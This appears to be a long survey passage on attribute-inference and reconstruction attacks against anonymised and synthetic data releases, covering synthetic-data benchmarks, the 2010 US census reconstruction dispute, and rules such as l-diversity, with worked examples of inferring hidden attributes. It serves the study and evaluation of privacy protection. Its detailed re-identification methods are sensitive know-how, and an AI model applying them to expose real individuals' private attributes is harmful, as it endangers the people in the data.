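In the main experiment, the attacker had a release based on 10,000 Adult records, knew each target's age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status, and tried to infer nine hidden attributes. Golob and colleagues repeated everything on five separate samples. Always guessing the most common value scored about 10.5 on average.

| Release | Random forest | Nearest neighbour | CoBP-RA |
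|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 52.3 | 55.7 | 53.1 |
| TabDDPM | 38.9 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| Synthpop | 28.8 | 26.9 | 30.7 |
| Rank swapping | 25.7 | 25.5 | 26.7 |
| TVAE | 24.1 | 22.1 | 27.6 |
| MST, epsilon 1 | 22.1 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| CTGAN | 21.2 | 19.3 | 24.9 |
| AIM, epsilon 1 | 20.9 | 15.4 | 22.4 |
| ARF | 20.5 | 18.6 | 23.8 |
| MST, epsilon 0.1 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 16.1 |
| Average, including three more MST tables | 26.5 | 24.9 | 28.2 |

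CoBP-RA, the best attack on average, beat a plain random forest by less than two points. The random forest scored from 16.0 to 52.3 depending on the release. Golob and colleagues conclude that the publisher's choice of method affects the risk far more than the attacker's skill does.

This holds only among competent attacks. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, scored 17.3 on cell suppression, 16.9 on TabDDPM and 16.7 on Synthpop, so a tester who relied on it would think the three releases were about equally safe. The choice of attack also mattered a great deal for the rank-swapped table in the NIST exercise, where the winning team's best entry scored 1,078 and its other two scored 438 and 426.

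The averages also include attributes that are not private. One of the nine hidden attributes is a numeric code for education level, which the attacker already knows. On TabDDPM's table, the random forest scored 90.0 on that code, 77.9 on income, 9.7 on capital gains and 0.9 on a statistical weight with 8,477 different values. Without the education code, the forest's average would fall from 38.9 to about 32.

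Which releases reveal most also depends on the data. Rank swapping looks fairly safe on Adult, but on 1,000 records from the diabetes survey a nearest-neighbour attack scored 83.5, while always guessing the most common value scores 42.5. On the business survey, CoBP-RA scored 80.8 against a baseline of 32.1. This is probably because rank swapping altered more of the table on Adult, where it shuffled six of the 15 columns, including age, which the attacker was using to find people. The other two datasets have only a few numeric columns, so most of each record was released unchanged.

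On the business survey, no attack on TabDDPM's synthetic table did better than guessing the most common value, but the model had failed to learn the 130 columns and the table was of little use.

TabPFN, a pretrained neural network, did best on small tables. With 1,000 Adult records, it narrowly beat the random forest on cell suppression (51.1 to 49.6) and on TabDDPM (48.9 to 48.6). With 10,000 records, it lost on cell suppression (46.3 to 52.3). Golob and colleagues attribute this to its design for small samples. But TabPFN was limited to 1,024 rows, so it could not use most of the larger tables. Where the release contains real records, the omitted rows usually included the target's own. TabPFN also did worse than the forest at 1,000 rows when the attacker knew everything about a person except income (60.8 to 67.0).

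### Which releases give away a person's own record

An attack can score well by using general patterns, so Golob and colleagues also measured the memorisation gap, the difference between an attack's scores on people in the data and on held-out people. They took 1,000 Adult records and gave the attacker every attribute except income. The scores below are averages over a random forest, a nearest-neighbour attack and a neural network. Guessing would score 50.

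| Release | People in the data | Held-out people | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 | 17.6 to 22.4 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 | 10.9 to 16.1 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 | 10.8 to 15.3 |
| ARF | 65.9 | 63.6 | 2.3 | −3.2 to 7.8 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 | −2.4 to 5.7 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 | −1.9 to 2.9 |
| MST, epsilon 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 | −1.6 to 2.1 |
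| TVAE | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 | −1.6 to 1.4 |

Only the first three gaps are clearly above zero. Synthpop and TabDDPM are the most useful pair to compare, because both reproduce the original data closely and attackers did equally well on held-out people with either. Attackers scored 13.5 points higher on people in the data than on held-out people when using TabDDPM's table, and 1.6 points higher when using Synthpop's. Dividing each gap by the largest gap possible given the held-out score, as Anonymeter does, gives 0.74 for cell suppression, 0.50 for TabDDPM, 0.41 for rank swapping and 0.06 for Synthpop.

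Synthpop's result rests on five samples, and its interval still allows a gap of nearly six points. It also did much worse on the California housing data, whose columns are all numeric. There Golob and colleagues measured the size of the attacker's error, which is about 0.24 for someone who always guesses the average. The random forest's errors were:

| Release | Records in the data | Held-out records | Difference |
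|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Synthpop | 0.107 | 0.140 | 0.033 |
| Rank swapping | 0.092 | 0.109 | 0.017 |

On this data, Synthpop leaked as much about the records it was trained on as TabDDPM did. This may be because Synthpop's trees by default draw new values from the real ones, and an exact figure such as a house price can belong to a single record.

A tester needs an attack that can detect memorisation. On the same housing tables, an attack that fitted one linear model to all the rows predicted reasonably well, but found a difference of only 0.001 for both TabDDPM and Synthpop. CoBP-RA had larger errors than either of the other attacks but found the biggest differences, over 0.11. It uses the rows nearest the target, where a copied record would appear.

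Scores based only on matching rows can also rank releases in the wrong order of risk. Golob and colleagues computed a simplified version of an older disclosure score, which counts a person as exposed if few people share their known attributes, the matching rows give the right answer and that answer is rare. Rank swapping scored 0.089, which would make it safer than Synthpop (0.148) and TVAE (0.104), although it had by far the largest gap of the three.

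### Why altered records and diffusion models stand out

Cell suppression and rank swapping start from real records and change or delete part of the table. Anyone whose record survives suppression appears in the release with every value intact, which is why the nearest-neighbour attack beat the more elaborate ones on that release. Rank swapping changes the numeric columns but keeps each person's income with their occupation, marital status and native country.

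A diffusion model's network can be large enough to store some of its training records, even though the model contains no table of them. Golob and colleagues trained theirs for 200,000 steps. Their explanation is that such a network learns general patterns where many records are alike and encodes individual records where a combination of values is rare. Language and image models are known to reproduce training examples in a similar way.

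The number of records in the original data affects the two kinds of release differently. Golob and colleagues attacked the diabetes data with 1,000 and then 100,000 records. A random forest scored as follows, and the commonest value scored about 42 both times:

| Release | 1,000 records | 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 58.6 | 87.1 |
| Rank swapping | 75.6 | 62.9 |
| TabDDPM | 75.1 | 47.7 |
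| Synthpop | 46.9 | 47.3 |

When suppression is used to meet the rule of five, a large table reveals more than a small one because fewer records are deleted. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a particular combination of age, sex, education and other attributes. In a table of 1,000 people, anyone with that combination is probably the only one, so the software deletes the record. In a table of 100,000, about ten people share it, so the software releases their records unaltered.

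TabDDPM became much safer with more data. Its network size and number of training steps were the same in both experiments, so it had less capacity per record when there were 100,000 records. On Adult, its score fell from 48.6 to 38.9 when the table grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records.

Golob and colleagues describe altered real data as generally more exposed in larger tables, but the rank-swapped table became less exposed. The attacker knows only ten attributes, five of them with two possible values, so more people in a larger population share the same known values, which probably makes a simple lookup less reliable. A publisher who tests a method on a small pilot sample could therefore overestimate or underestimate the full table's exposure.

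### Synthetic records made from a few neighbours

Some synthetic data generators work much like the methods that alter real records. Lautraite and colleagues studied three that build each artificial record from a real one and its nearest neighbours. SMOTE picks a random point on the line between a record and one neighbour. Avatar, the basis of a commercial product that several hospitals use, takes a weighted average of the neighbours. Simulant copies each attribute, or group of related attributes, from a randomly chosen neighbour and adds a little noise.

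One study compared synthetic tables with an untouched half of the real data and counted the columns that each synthetic table predicted better. Each synthetic record could draw on ten neighbours.

| Dataset | SMOTE | Avatar | Simulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| HIV trial | 100% | 88% | 28% |
| California housing | 89% | 78% | 0% |

Fresh real records would normally be a better guide to real people than artificial ones. If the artificial table is the better guide on nearly every column, its rows must be unusually close to the records of the people they came from. The number of such columns doesn't show how large the advantage was, so it can't be compared with the gaps in points that Golob and colleagues report.

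Simulant's records were the hardest to trace to the real records behind them, but an attacker who held the entire original dataset could still trace between 1.8 and 5.3 percent of them. A random guess would succeed at most once in 450 tries. The same attack traced 10 to 29 percent of Avatar's records and 35 to 54 percent of SMOTE's. Few real attackers would have the original data, so these figures are better read as a measure of how close the artificial records stay to real ones.

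Two open medical releases about multiple sclerosis used Avatar with only two neighbours per record. Lautraite and colleagues didn't attack those releases, but tested the same setting on three other datasets. From the artificial breast cancer table alone, they reconstructed 122 of 449 real records, and 80 percent of their reconstructions were correct. One of the distance checks that Avatar's developers recommend had given this table a reassuring score of about 98 percent. On the other two datasets, at most 6 percent of the reconstructions were correct, so an attacker could not have told the real records from the false ones.

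In *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026) replaced artificial records that were too close to real ones in CTGAN and TVAE tables, and the success of attribute inference hardly changed. That fits the benchmark, where these two generators had almost no memorisation gap. Removing near-copies does little to stop an attacker who relies on general patterns.

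### Who is exposed

An average can be low while a few people are badly exposed. Golob and colleagues marked the tenth of people in the Adult data whose known attributes were most unusual. They used an isolation forest, a method that splits the data at random and notes how few splits are needed to separate a person from everyone else. It looks only at the known attributes, so it identifies people who would stand out before any attack. They then scored the random forest person by person:

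| Group (share of the data) | Cell suppression | TabDDPM | Synthpop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 33.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| White (85.3%) | 29.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Black (9.9%) | 61.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander (3.1%) | 52.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native (1.1%) | 4.1 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| Women (32.1%) | 42.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Men (67.9%) | 28.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Unusual tenth compared with the rest | 2.3 times | 3.4 times | 1.0 times |

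In synthetic data generated by TabDDPM, the people at risk are the unusual ones. American Indians and Alaska Natives had a risk score seven times that of White people, because few synthetic records show their combination of attributes and those few can be traced to a single real person.

Suppression protects the rarest people by deleting their records, which is why American Indians and Alaska Natives scored only 4.1. Most of the White majority stayed in the table and was exposed, but Black and Asian people were exposed about twice as much as White people, and the most unusual tenth of people 2.3 times as much as everyone else. Golob and colleagues are therefore only partly right that suppression endangers common people. The most exposed people seem to be those unusual enough to have few lookalikes but not unusual enough for the software to delete their records.

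The scores in this table are on a different scale from the earlier ones. They count an attribute more when the person's value for it is rare, so the statistical weight, which is nearly unique to each person, probably counts far more than income. Part of the difference between groups may therefore come from a number nobody minds revealing. Scores for single attributes are easier to interpret. On TabDDPM's table, attacks did 21 points better on occupation for the unusual tenth than for everyone else, and 18 points better on working hours. They also did 11 points better on income, but always guessing the most common value gave the same difference, so it comes from the data.

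The size of these effects is also uncertain. For the same attack on TabDDPM's table, Golob and colleagues report the unusual tenth as 3.4 times as exposed in one place and 2.6 times in another. The smallest groups have about 70 and 110 people. For MST, no group's score was far from the average, but the average was only about 0.25, which leaves little room for differences between groups.

Membership inference would pick out different people than attribute inference. Golob and colleagues ranked the 10,000 people behind one synthetic table made with TabDDPM, first by how close the nearest synthetic record was and then by how well an attacker could predict their hidden attributes. The two methods put 3,269 people in opposite halves of the ranking. The people only the distance method flagged were mostly typical people with rare hidden values and a near-copy in the table. The people only the prediction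 method flagged were more often unusual people, women and members of racial minorities, with common hidden values and no near-copy. A publisher who checks only for near-copies would miss this second group.

### People who resemble their neighbours

Kabir, Sultana and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* They studied attacks on trained models, in which the attacker has no released table. The attacker knows every attribute of a person except one, such as marital status, as well as the true outcome the model is supposed to predict. The attacker then gets the model's prediction for each possible marital status and infers the real one from the results.

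One study calls a record vulnerable if the attack correctly guesses its sensitive value, such as marital status. A simple rule predicts this from the record's neighbours, meaning records with the same outcome and otherwise similar values. The rule classifies the record as vulnerable if the person's marital status is more common among the neighbours than in the whole dataset. It uses no model or attack, yet it correctly classified 88 to 99 percent of the records in three datasets when the target was a neural network.

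To check the cause, they took 100 census records, changed each one's neighbourhood so that half the neighbours were married and half single, and trained a new model each time. Their two attacks then got 51 and 49 of the 100 right, no better than chance.

In Kabir and colleagues' data, the vulnerable people are those who resemble the people around them, while in Golob and colleagues' diffusion experiment they are those who don't. The two groups of researchers measure different things. Kabir and colleagues count every correct guess, including those an attacker could make from general knowledge. People whose neighbours share their value are the easiest to predict from other people's records, and this would mostly still be true if their own records were missing. An attacker with only other people's records and no access to the model guessed the sex of Texas hospital patients correctly 69.0 percent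 of the time, compared with 68.6 and 70.4 percent for the two attacks on the model.

So the neighbour rule mainly finds people who are predictable. A publisher who wants to know whom the release itself endangers also needs the comparison with held-out people. The rule was also less reliable for a random forest, where it was right for only 77.6 percent of records under one attack. It missed more than a fifth of the people whose attribute that attack guessed correctly. Perhaps the forest had fitted some individual records closely, though Kabir and colleagues didn't test this.

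The rule requires everyone's true values, so only the data holder can apply it. An attacker can instead try creating artificial neighbours and measuring how the model's confidence changes. On Adult, about 84 percent of guesses were correct for the quarter of people this method ranked highest, compared with about 70 percent overall. On newer census data, the method added only about four points. An attacker can therefore sometimes identify the easy targets in advance, which an average over everyone would not show.

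### What the attacker has to know

Golob and colleagues varied the attributes known to the attacker to see which attackers gain most. On the Adult dataset, a random forest given only age, sex and race scored 12.5, barely above the 11.5 for random guessing. Adding native country, education and marital status raised the score to 28.0. Adding four more attributes (occupation, type of employer, family relationship and working hours) raised it only to 30.7.

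Much of the jump from 12.5 to 28.0 may come from the column that recodes education. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers scored only the five attributes that stayed hidden throughout, including that one. If its score rises from about 10 to nearly 90 once the attacker knows the education level, the average over the five rises by about 16 points, close to the actual increase of 15.5.

Their next comparison gave each attacker six known attributes. One attacker knew the demographic attributes above, and the other knew occupation, employer type, family relationship, working hours, the education number and the statistical weight. The random forest scored 24.2 for the first attacker and 27.8 for the second. The only three attributes hidden from both were income and two kinds of capital income that attackers rarely guess. If the whole difference came from income, it would be about eleven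 points on that attribute. Naive Bayes did better for the demographic attacker, scoring 24.6 against 21.0 for the other.

On the diabetes survey, demographic knowledge helped attackers more than knowledge of habits and medical care. An attacker who knew ten attributes such as age, body mass index, general health and income scored 33.6 with a random forest, while one who knew ten attributes about habits and medical care scored 29.6. Always guessing the most common value scored 27.4. Going from four known attributes to sixteen added only 1.6 points.

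Golob and colleagues conclude that it matters more which attributes an attacker knows than how many. The evidence is reasonable but thin, because it comes from a few hidden attributes in two datasets. An employer who knows a person's job and hours can therefore pose quite a different threat from a stranger with a voter list, even when both attack the same table. A publisher can't tell which is more dangerous without testing both attacks.

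### How far the results carry over to real releases

These experiments use only public data, much of it old. The researchers made the releases themselves, mostly by applying one method at a time with the software's default settings. A statistical office usually combines several methods and adjusts them to its data, so its table could be safer or less safe than any in the benchmark. Public data will also make it harder to test attacks that use language models, because a model may have been trained on the Adult records and would then appear to infer values it had memorised.

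The tester also decides what the attacker knows. In the benchmark, every known value is correct and every target is in the original data. A real attacker may have an outdated address or the wrong occupation, and may not know whether the target is in the table. But the benchmark's attacker never sees the generator's internal parameters, and access to them could make the attacks stronger.

When the researchers reran the scoring on identical inputs, the scores changed by about 1 percent of their value, and those for the smallest groups changed more. They advise against reading anything into differences of less than half a point.

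The benchmark stops at 130 columns, while genetic data and purchase records can have thousands, and several of the strongest attacks become very slow at that size. It also leaves out tables generated by language models. Golob and colleagues expect that a language model fine-tuned on the original records without differential privacy would have the same weakness as TabDDPM, because both are large models that learn directly from individual records. They suggest measuring the memorisation gap first.

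## What did the dispute over the 2010 US census show?

Golob and colleagues' attackers all start from a table with one row per person, but in the best-known dispute over attribute inference, the attackers started from totals. After the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau published counts of people by sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity for areas as small as a census block, which can have a single resident. The bureau's own researchers later turned these counts back into individual records and used them to infer people's race and ethnicity from their block, age and sex. The bureau then changed how it protects the census. Critics replied that anyone could have guessed most of the inferred races and ethnicities.

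The bureau had set much stricter rules for individual records than for totals. Its public microdata from 2010 contained only a 10 percent sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. The totals had no such limits, because the bureau assumed that combining people's data concealed individuals. It protected the totals mainly by swapping some households between areas before counting.

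### Turning totals back into records

Database reconstruction means finding a set of individual records that would produce the published totals. Take an invented block with six residents, all either Black or White. One table gives sex by age: one man under 40, two older men, two women under 40 and one older woman. Another table shows one Black man and two Black women. A third shows one Black resident under 40 and two who are older. Let a, b, c and d be the numbers of Black residents among the younger men, older men, younger women and older women:

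- a + b = 1 (Black men)
- c + d = 2 (Black women)
- a + c = 1 (Black residents under 40)
- b + d = 2 (older Black residents)

The first and third equations give b = c = 1 − a, so the second gives d = 1 + a. Since the block has only one older woman, d can't be more than 1, so a must be 0. The only younger man is therefore White and the only older woman is Black, although no table gives race by sex and age together. Without the third table, four solutions would fit, and the attacker could not be sure of either person's race.

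Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that this problem affects published counts in general. Suppose a publisher holds a yes-or-no fact about each of n people and releases many counts of the "yes" answers in different groups, each with a small error. If the errors stay well below √n, any table that fits all the counts is right about nearly everyone, because a table that is wrong about many people would give a clearly different count for some group. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so errors of two or three people per count would not protect them, and the publisher would have to add larger errors or release fewer counts.

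The bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) is the bureau researchers' fullest account of what an attacker can do with these statistics. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and three tables are enough to show that he was a White, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and software found that only one set of 16 records fits the block's tables. Four of the residents were White, including the only man aged 67 to 69, so a neighbour who knows his age can work out his race from the tables.

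### The first figures and the objection from chance

Abowd (2019) reported the first results in *Staring Down the Database Reconstruction Theorem*, a talk he gave as the bureau's chief scientist. The rebuilt records matched the confidential ones exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for 46 percent of the population, and for 71 percent if age could be off by a year. The researchers then linked the rebuilt records to commercial databases that contained names. This gave a name to 45 percent of the population, and 38 percent of those links were correct when checked against the confidential data, so 52 million people, or 17 percent of the population, were re-identified. In the talk, the 17 percent is the share of people re-identified, although Francis and Wagner later described it as the share of records rebuilt exactly.

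Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, estimated how many matches an attacker would get without the tables. They simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes, drawing each person's age and sex at random from the national distribution. They then drew new random combinations of age and sex and searched for each one in every block. On average, 52.6 percent of the searches found a match. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their real block would be right for 77.8 percent of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 percent, close to the bureau's match rate of 46 percent.

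The simulation gives good reason for caution about the headline figure, but it has two weaknesses. Abowd and colleagues point out that it lets many random draws match the same resident, while their own procedure uses each resident only once. The simulation also can't explain the results for small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random draws matched on age and sex only 2.6 percent of the time, while the bureau matched just over 20 percent of records on all attributes.

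Ruggles and Van Riper explained the 20 percent by pointing out that the main block tables give ages in five-year groups, so anyone who guesses a year within the right group will be correct one time in five. But this implies that the tables reveal nearly everything except a person's exact age. When the bureau's researchers later compared records by age group instead of exact age, 91.9 percent of the rebuilt records matched the confidential ones.

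Ruggles and Van Riper also doubted that anyone would attempt such an attack. They argued that an intruder could not tell which inferences were true, and that age, race and home ownership are often available from voter or property records.

### Guessing the majority

By 2021 the bureau had also reported that an attacker who knew everyone's exact address, age and sex could correctly re-identify about 179 million people, or 58 percent of the population. The attack guessed race and ethnicity for 85 percent of the people on the attacker's list, and about 75 percent of those guesses were right.

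Francis matched that precision without rebuilding any records. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), he assigned everyone in each block the block's most common race and ethnicity, which requires only an address. His guesses were also right 75 percent of the time, but they covered 98 percent of people. For 11 percent of people, the guess was almost certain to be right because everyone on their block had the same race and ethnicity.

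Francis ran this attack on a version of the 2010 data that the bureau had already protected with its new method, which adds random noise to satisfy differential privacy. The noise made almost no difference to the results outside the smallest blocks. The bureau had said it wanted people to be able to draw such general conclusions from its tables. Francis concluded that the bureau had counted permitted inferences as leaks, and that there was no compelling evidence it had needed a new method. He limited this conclusion to race and ethnicity, noting that an attack on age, for example, would be much less precise.

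### People who differ from their neighbours

In their revised analysis, Abowd and colleagues largely concede the point about averages. Across the whole population, guessing that each person had the most common race or ethnicity on their block did better than the rebuilt records when the attacker had commercial data, and almost as well when the attacker had perfect data. The researchers therefore turned to people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common on their block, for whom this guess is wrong. They narrowed the group further to those who were the only person of their sex and age group on the block, and to blocks where only one set of records fits the tables.

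The table shows how often each method's guesses about race and ethnicity were right:

| Method | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, perfect data | Narrow group, commercial data | Narrow group, perfect data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's majority | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |
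| The confidential census file itself | 49.4% | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |

The 95 percent accuracy covers only the people the attacker made a guess about, while the 0.3 percent of the population often quoted beside it is the whole narrow group. With commercial data, that group has 908,000 people. The attacker guessed about 587,000 of them and was right about 560,000. With perfect data, the group has 3.4 million people, and the attacker was right about 2.3 million of the 2.4 million it guessed. The paper's abstract says that an attacker can correctly infer the answers of 3.4 million people with 95 percent accuracy, which overstates the number by about a million. The attacker found no matching record for most of the rest of the group, probably because the bureau had swapped their households into another block.

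The comparison with the majority guess proves little here, because the researchers chose people for whom that guess is wrong. The proportional guess, at about 20 percent, is a better baseline, but it is still weak because it does not use names, which the attacker has. A surname can be a strong clue to ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge this and leave names out of both sides of the comparison. A baseline that used names would be higher, though probably still far below 95 percent for most people.

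The 95 percent is also not quite what a real attacker would achieve, because the researchers used the confidential answers to decide who belonged to the group. An attacker would have to pick out the rebuilt records that differ from their neighbours, and some of those are on the block only because swapping moved a household there. For the commercial data, the researchers counted only people whom the file placed on the correct block, and a buyer can't tell which entries those are. Across the whole population, only 49.4 percent of guesses were correct even when the confidential census file was linked to the commercial data. The figure for perfect data is therefore more useful. It describes an attacker who knows the target, such as a neighbour or landlord, and its main remaining flaw is how the researchers picked the group.

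Despite these flaws, the result is strong evidence of a leak, because if one of these people had not answered the census, the tables would have contained no record for the attacker to find.

### A small share or many people?

Francis and Wagner accept that the revised attack shows "a meaningful vulnerability", but add that it is "arguably not a meaningful risk". They calculate that it covers 0.3 percent of the population with commercial data and about 1 percent with perfect data. An attacker who wants to know the race of one particular person will usually learn no more than a majority guess would give. They also say that nobody has shown that the original attack, which led the bureau to change its method, revealed more than such guesses.

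Abowd and colleagues argue that the bureau has a duty to each person who answers, so a correct inference that depends on someone's own answer is a breach, however few people it affects. They also see the narrow group as only the clearest case. Nearly 24 million people differ from the majority in blocks of fewer than 100 residents, and more than half of the guesses about them from rebuilt records were right. Abowd and colleagues argue that the same method could reveal more sensitive facts, such as whether a couple is of the same sex, a child is adopted, or a household has more people than its lease allows. They did not test this, and they used only 34 of the 180 sets of tables.

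As with the 50 highest earners, a percentage of the whole population understates the risk to people an attacker targets. An attacker looking for the only Asian family on an otherwise White street is looking for the people the tables expose. A marketing firm that wants everyone's ethnicity would do almost as well, with less work, by guessing that each person belongs to the local majority.

### Telling the right records from the wrong ones

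Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities, so the bureau's result depended on which one its software happened to find.

The bureau's researchers responded by calculating how much two reconstructions of the same block can differ. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, they can't differ on sex, age group, race or ethnicity. Nationally, at most 20.1 percent of records could differ. Muralidhar is right that many solutions exist if exact ages are included, but the attack on race doesn't need exact ages. An attacker can do this calculation from public data alone. Using 34 sets of tables instead of 32 raised the number of people in fully determined blocks from 82.9 million to 97.2 million. These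 results are certain only for the swapped file that the bureau used to make its tables, but that file agrees with the original answers on about 96 percent of records.

Even where several solutions remain, an attacker can rank the rows in them by how likely they are to be real. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, run a solver many times from random starting points to produce many different tables that nearly fit the published counts. They rank each row by how often it appears, since a row that appears in almost every table is probably real. On census data, the top-ranked rows were right far more often than the best guesses based on knowledge of the wider population, so the ranking reflected information about the people in the dataset. This ranking gives an attacker the confidence score that Ruggles and Van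 Riper said was missing.

The bureau's experiment used billions of counts, but most publishers release far fewer. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2026) studies attribute inference from a small, fixed set of totals. The attack first checks whether the totals leave only one possible value for the target. If they don't, a classifier trained on simulated datasets estimates which value is more likely. The researchers tested the attack on public records that the bureau had made from the 2010 census with its new method, treating these records as real people. It found 14 percent of the people with a given value while wrongly naming one in a thousand of the others, which was much better than methods that rebuild the whole table. About 99 percent of the people it names have the value if half of the targets do, but only about 59 percent if one in a hundred does. Publishing only a few totals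 therefore does not by itself protect everyone.

### From added noise to a ban on noise

The bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. It added noise to the detailed tables, including those that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state populations that determine how many seats each state has in Congress. Republican officials in Alabama sued unsuccessfully in 2021 to stop this, and states drew their districts from the noisy data.

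To test the new method, Abowd and colleagues applied it to the 2010 answers and repeated their attack. In the narrow group with commercial data, the attacker now made 193,000 guesses instead of 587,000, and only 21.7 percent were right, about the same as guessing in proportion to the block's mix. Swapping half of all households still left the attacker right 76.4 percent of the time. They also tried the suppression rules from the 1980 census, which would have removed up to 87.7 percent of the block-level redistricting tables. They had worked on the new method themselves, so their judgment that it was the best option is not neutral. But they published the code and the public data needed to rebuild the records, so outsiders can check that part of the work.

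The Department of Commerce's June 2026 order rules out this approach for new products, along with the swapping that the Census Bureau used in 2010. For 2030, the bureau plans to publish a trial dataset in mid-2027 and use public comments to decide how to protect the real data. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Abowd, who has since left the bureau. He says the redistricting data will need a complete redesign, that coarsening will drastically reduce the detail, and that most political mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but the bureau has to prepare in the meantime.

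## Can a release be protected against prediction and remain useful?

The Department of Commerce's order leaves the Census Bureau with coarsening and suppression, the methods used to achieve k-anonymity. K-anonymity did not protect Bob, because everyone in his group had the same illness, so later rules also restrict the sensitive values within each group.

### Rules about the hidden values in a group

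Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity, which requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the hidden attribute. The weakest of several interpretations only counts distinct values. Clifton and Tassa write in *On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy* that people usually apply a version in which no value may make up more than 1/ℓ of a group. If ℓ is 2, no diagnosis may cover more than half of a group. Two of the three groups in the hospital table pass this test, and Bob's fails. The publisher could regroup the records so that every group passes, but no regrouping would reach an ℓ of 3. Five of the twelve patients have cancer, which is more than a third, so cancer patients would always make up more than a third of at least one group.

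The rule can also give the wrong result for a group. Brickell and Shmatikov (2008), in *The Cost of Privacy*, give the example of a rare cancer that affects 1 percent of the people in a table. A group in which 30 percent have it can count as diverse, although an attacker learns that the target is thirty times as likely to have this cancer as the average person. An attacker learns nothing new from a group in which 1 percent have it, but that group fails the rule because nearly everyone in it has the same value.

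Another rule, t-closeness, avoids this mistake by comparing each group with the whole table. The mix of hidden values in a group may differ from the overall mix by at most a distance t. For categories such as diagnoses, the distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares. In the hospital table it works out as follows:

| Records | Cancer | Heart disease | Viral infection | Distance from whole table |
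|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table | 42% | 25% | 33% | |
| 1 to 4 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.42 |
| 5 to 8 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.17 |
| 9 to 12 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |

If t is 0.2, only the middle group passes. But the distance is a difference, not a ratio, so a rise from 1 to 30 percent counts as only 0.29 and would pass with a t of 0.3. Brickell and Shmatikov therefore suggest limiting the ratio between a value's share in the group and its share in the table. Their rule requires every diagnosis in the table to occur in every group.

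### Learning from the other groups

ℓ-diversity assumes that the attacker only counts the values in the target's own group. Kifer (2009), in *Attacks on Privacy and deFinetti's Theorem*, showed that an attacker can do better by learning from the other groups. Kifer, who had helped to write the ℓ-diversity paper, attacked a scheme called Anatomy. It publishes everyone's exact known attributes in one table and the hidden values in another, and links the two only by a group number. Kifer illustrates the attack with an invented hospital:

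| Group | People | Conditions in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | two smokers | cancer, flu |
| 2 | two non-smokers | flu, none |
| 3 | a smoker and a non-smoker | cancer, none |
| 4 | two smokers | cancer, none |
| 5 | two non-smokers | flu, none |
| 6 | a smoker and a non-smoker | cancer, none |

The target is the non-smoker in group 6. Based on her group alone, she has a 50 percent chance of cancer. But every group with a smoker includes a cancer patient and no group without a smoker does, so the cancer patient in group 6 is more likely to be the smoker. Kifer puts the target's chance of cancer at about 16 percent.

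The calculation can be done by hand because only four arrangements need comparing. In groups 1, 2, 4 and 5, both people have the same smoking status, so it doesn't matter who has which condition. Groups 3 and 6 each have two possible arrangements. The attacker assumes that each condition has its own unknown smoking rate and that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely beforehand. If k of the n people with a condition smoke, the probability that those particular k people smoke and the others don't is then proportional to 1 divided by the number of ways to choose k people from n. Arrangements in which nearly all or nearly none of the people with a condition smoke therefore get the most weight. The flu patients are the same in all four arrangements, so they don't affect the comparison.

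| Who has cancer in group 3 | Who has cancer in group 6 | Smokers among the 4 with cancer | Smokers among the 5 with no condition | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoker | smoker | 4 | 1 | 1 × 1/5 = 0.200 |
| non-smoker | smoker | 3 | 2 | 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.025 |
| smoker | non-smoker | 3 | 2 | 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.025 |
| non-smoker | non-smoker | 2 | 3 | 1/6 × 1/10 = 0.017 |

The target has cancer in the last two rows. Their weights add up to 0.042 out of a total of 0.267, or 16 percent.

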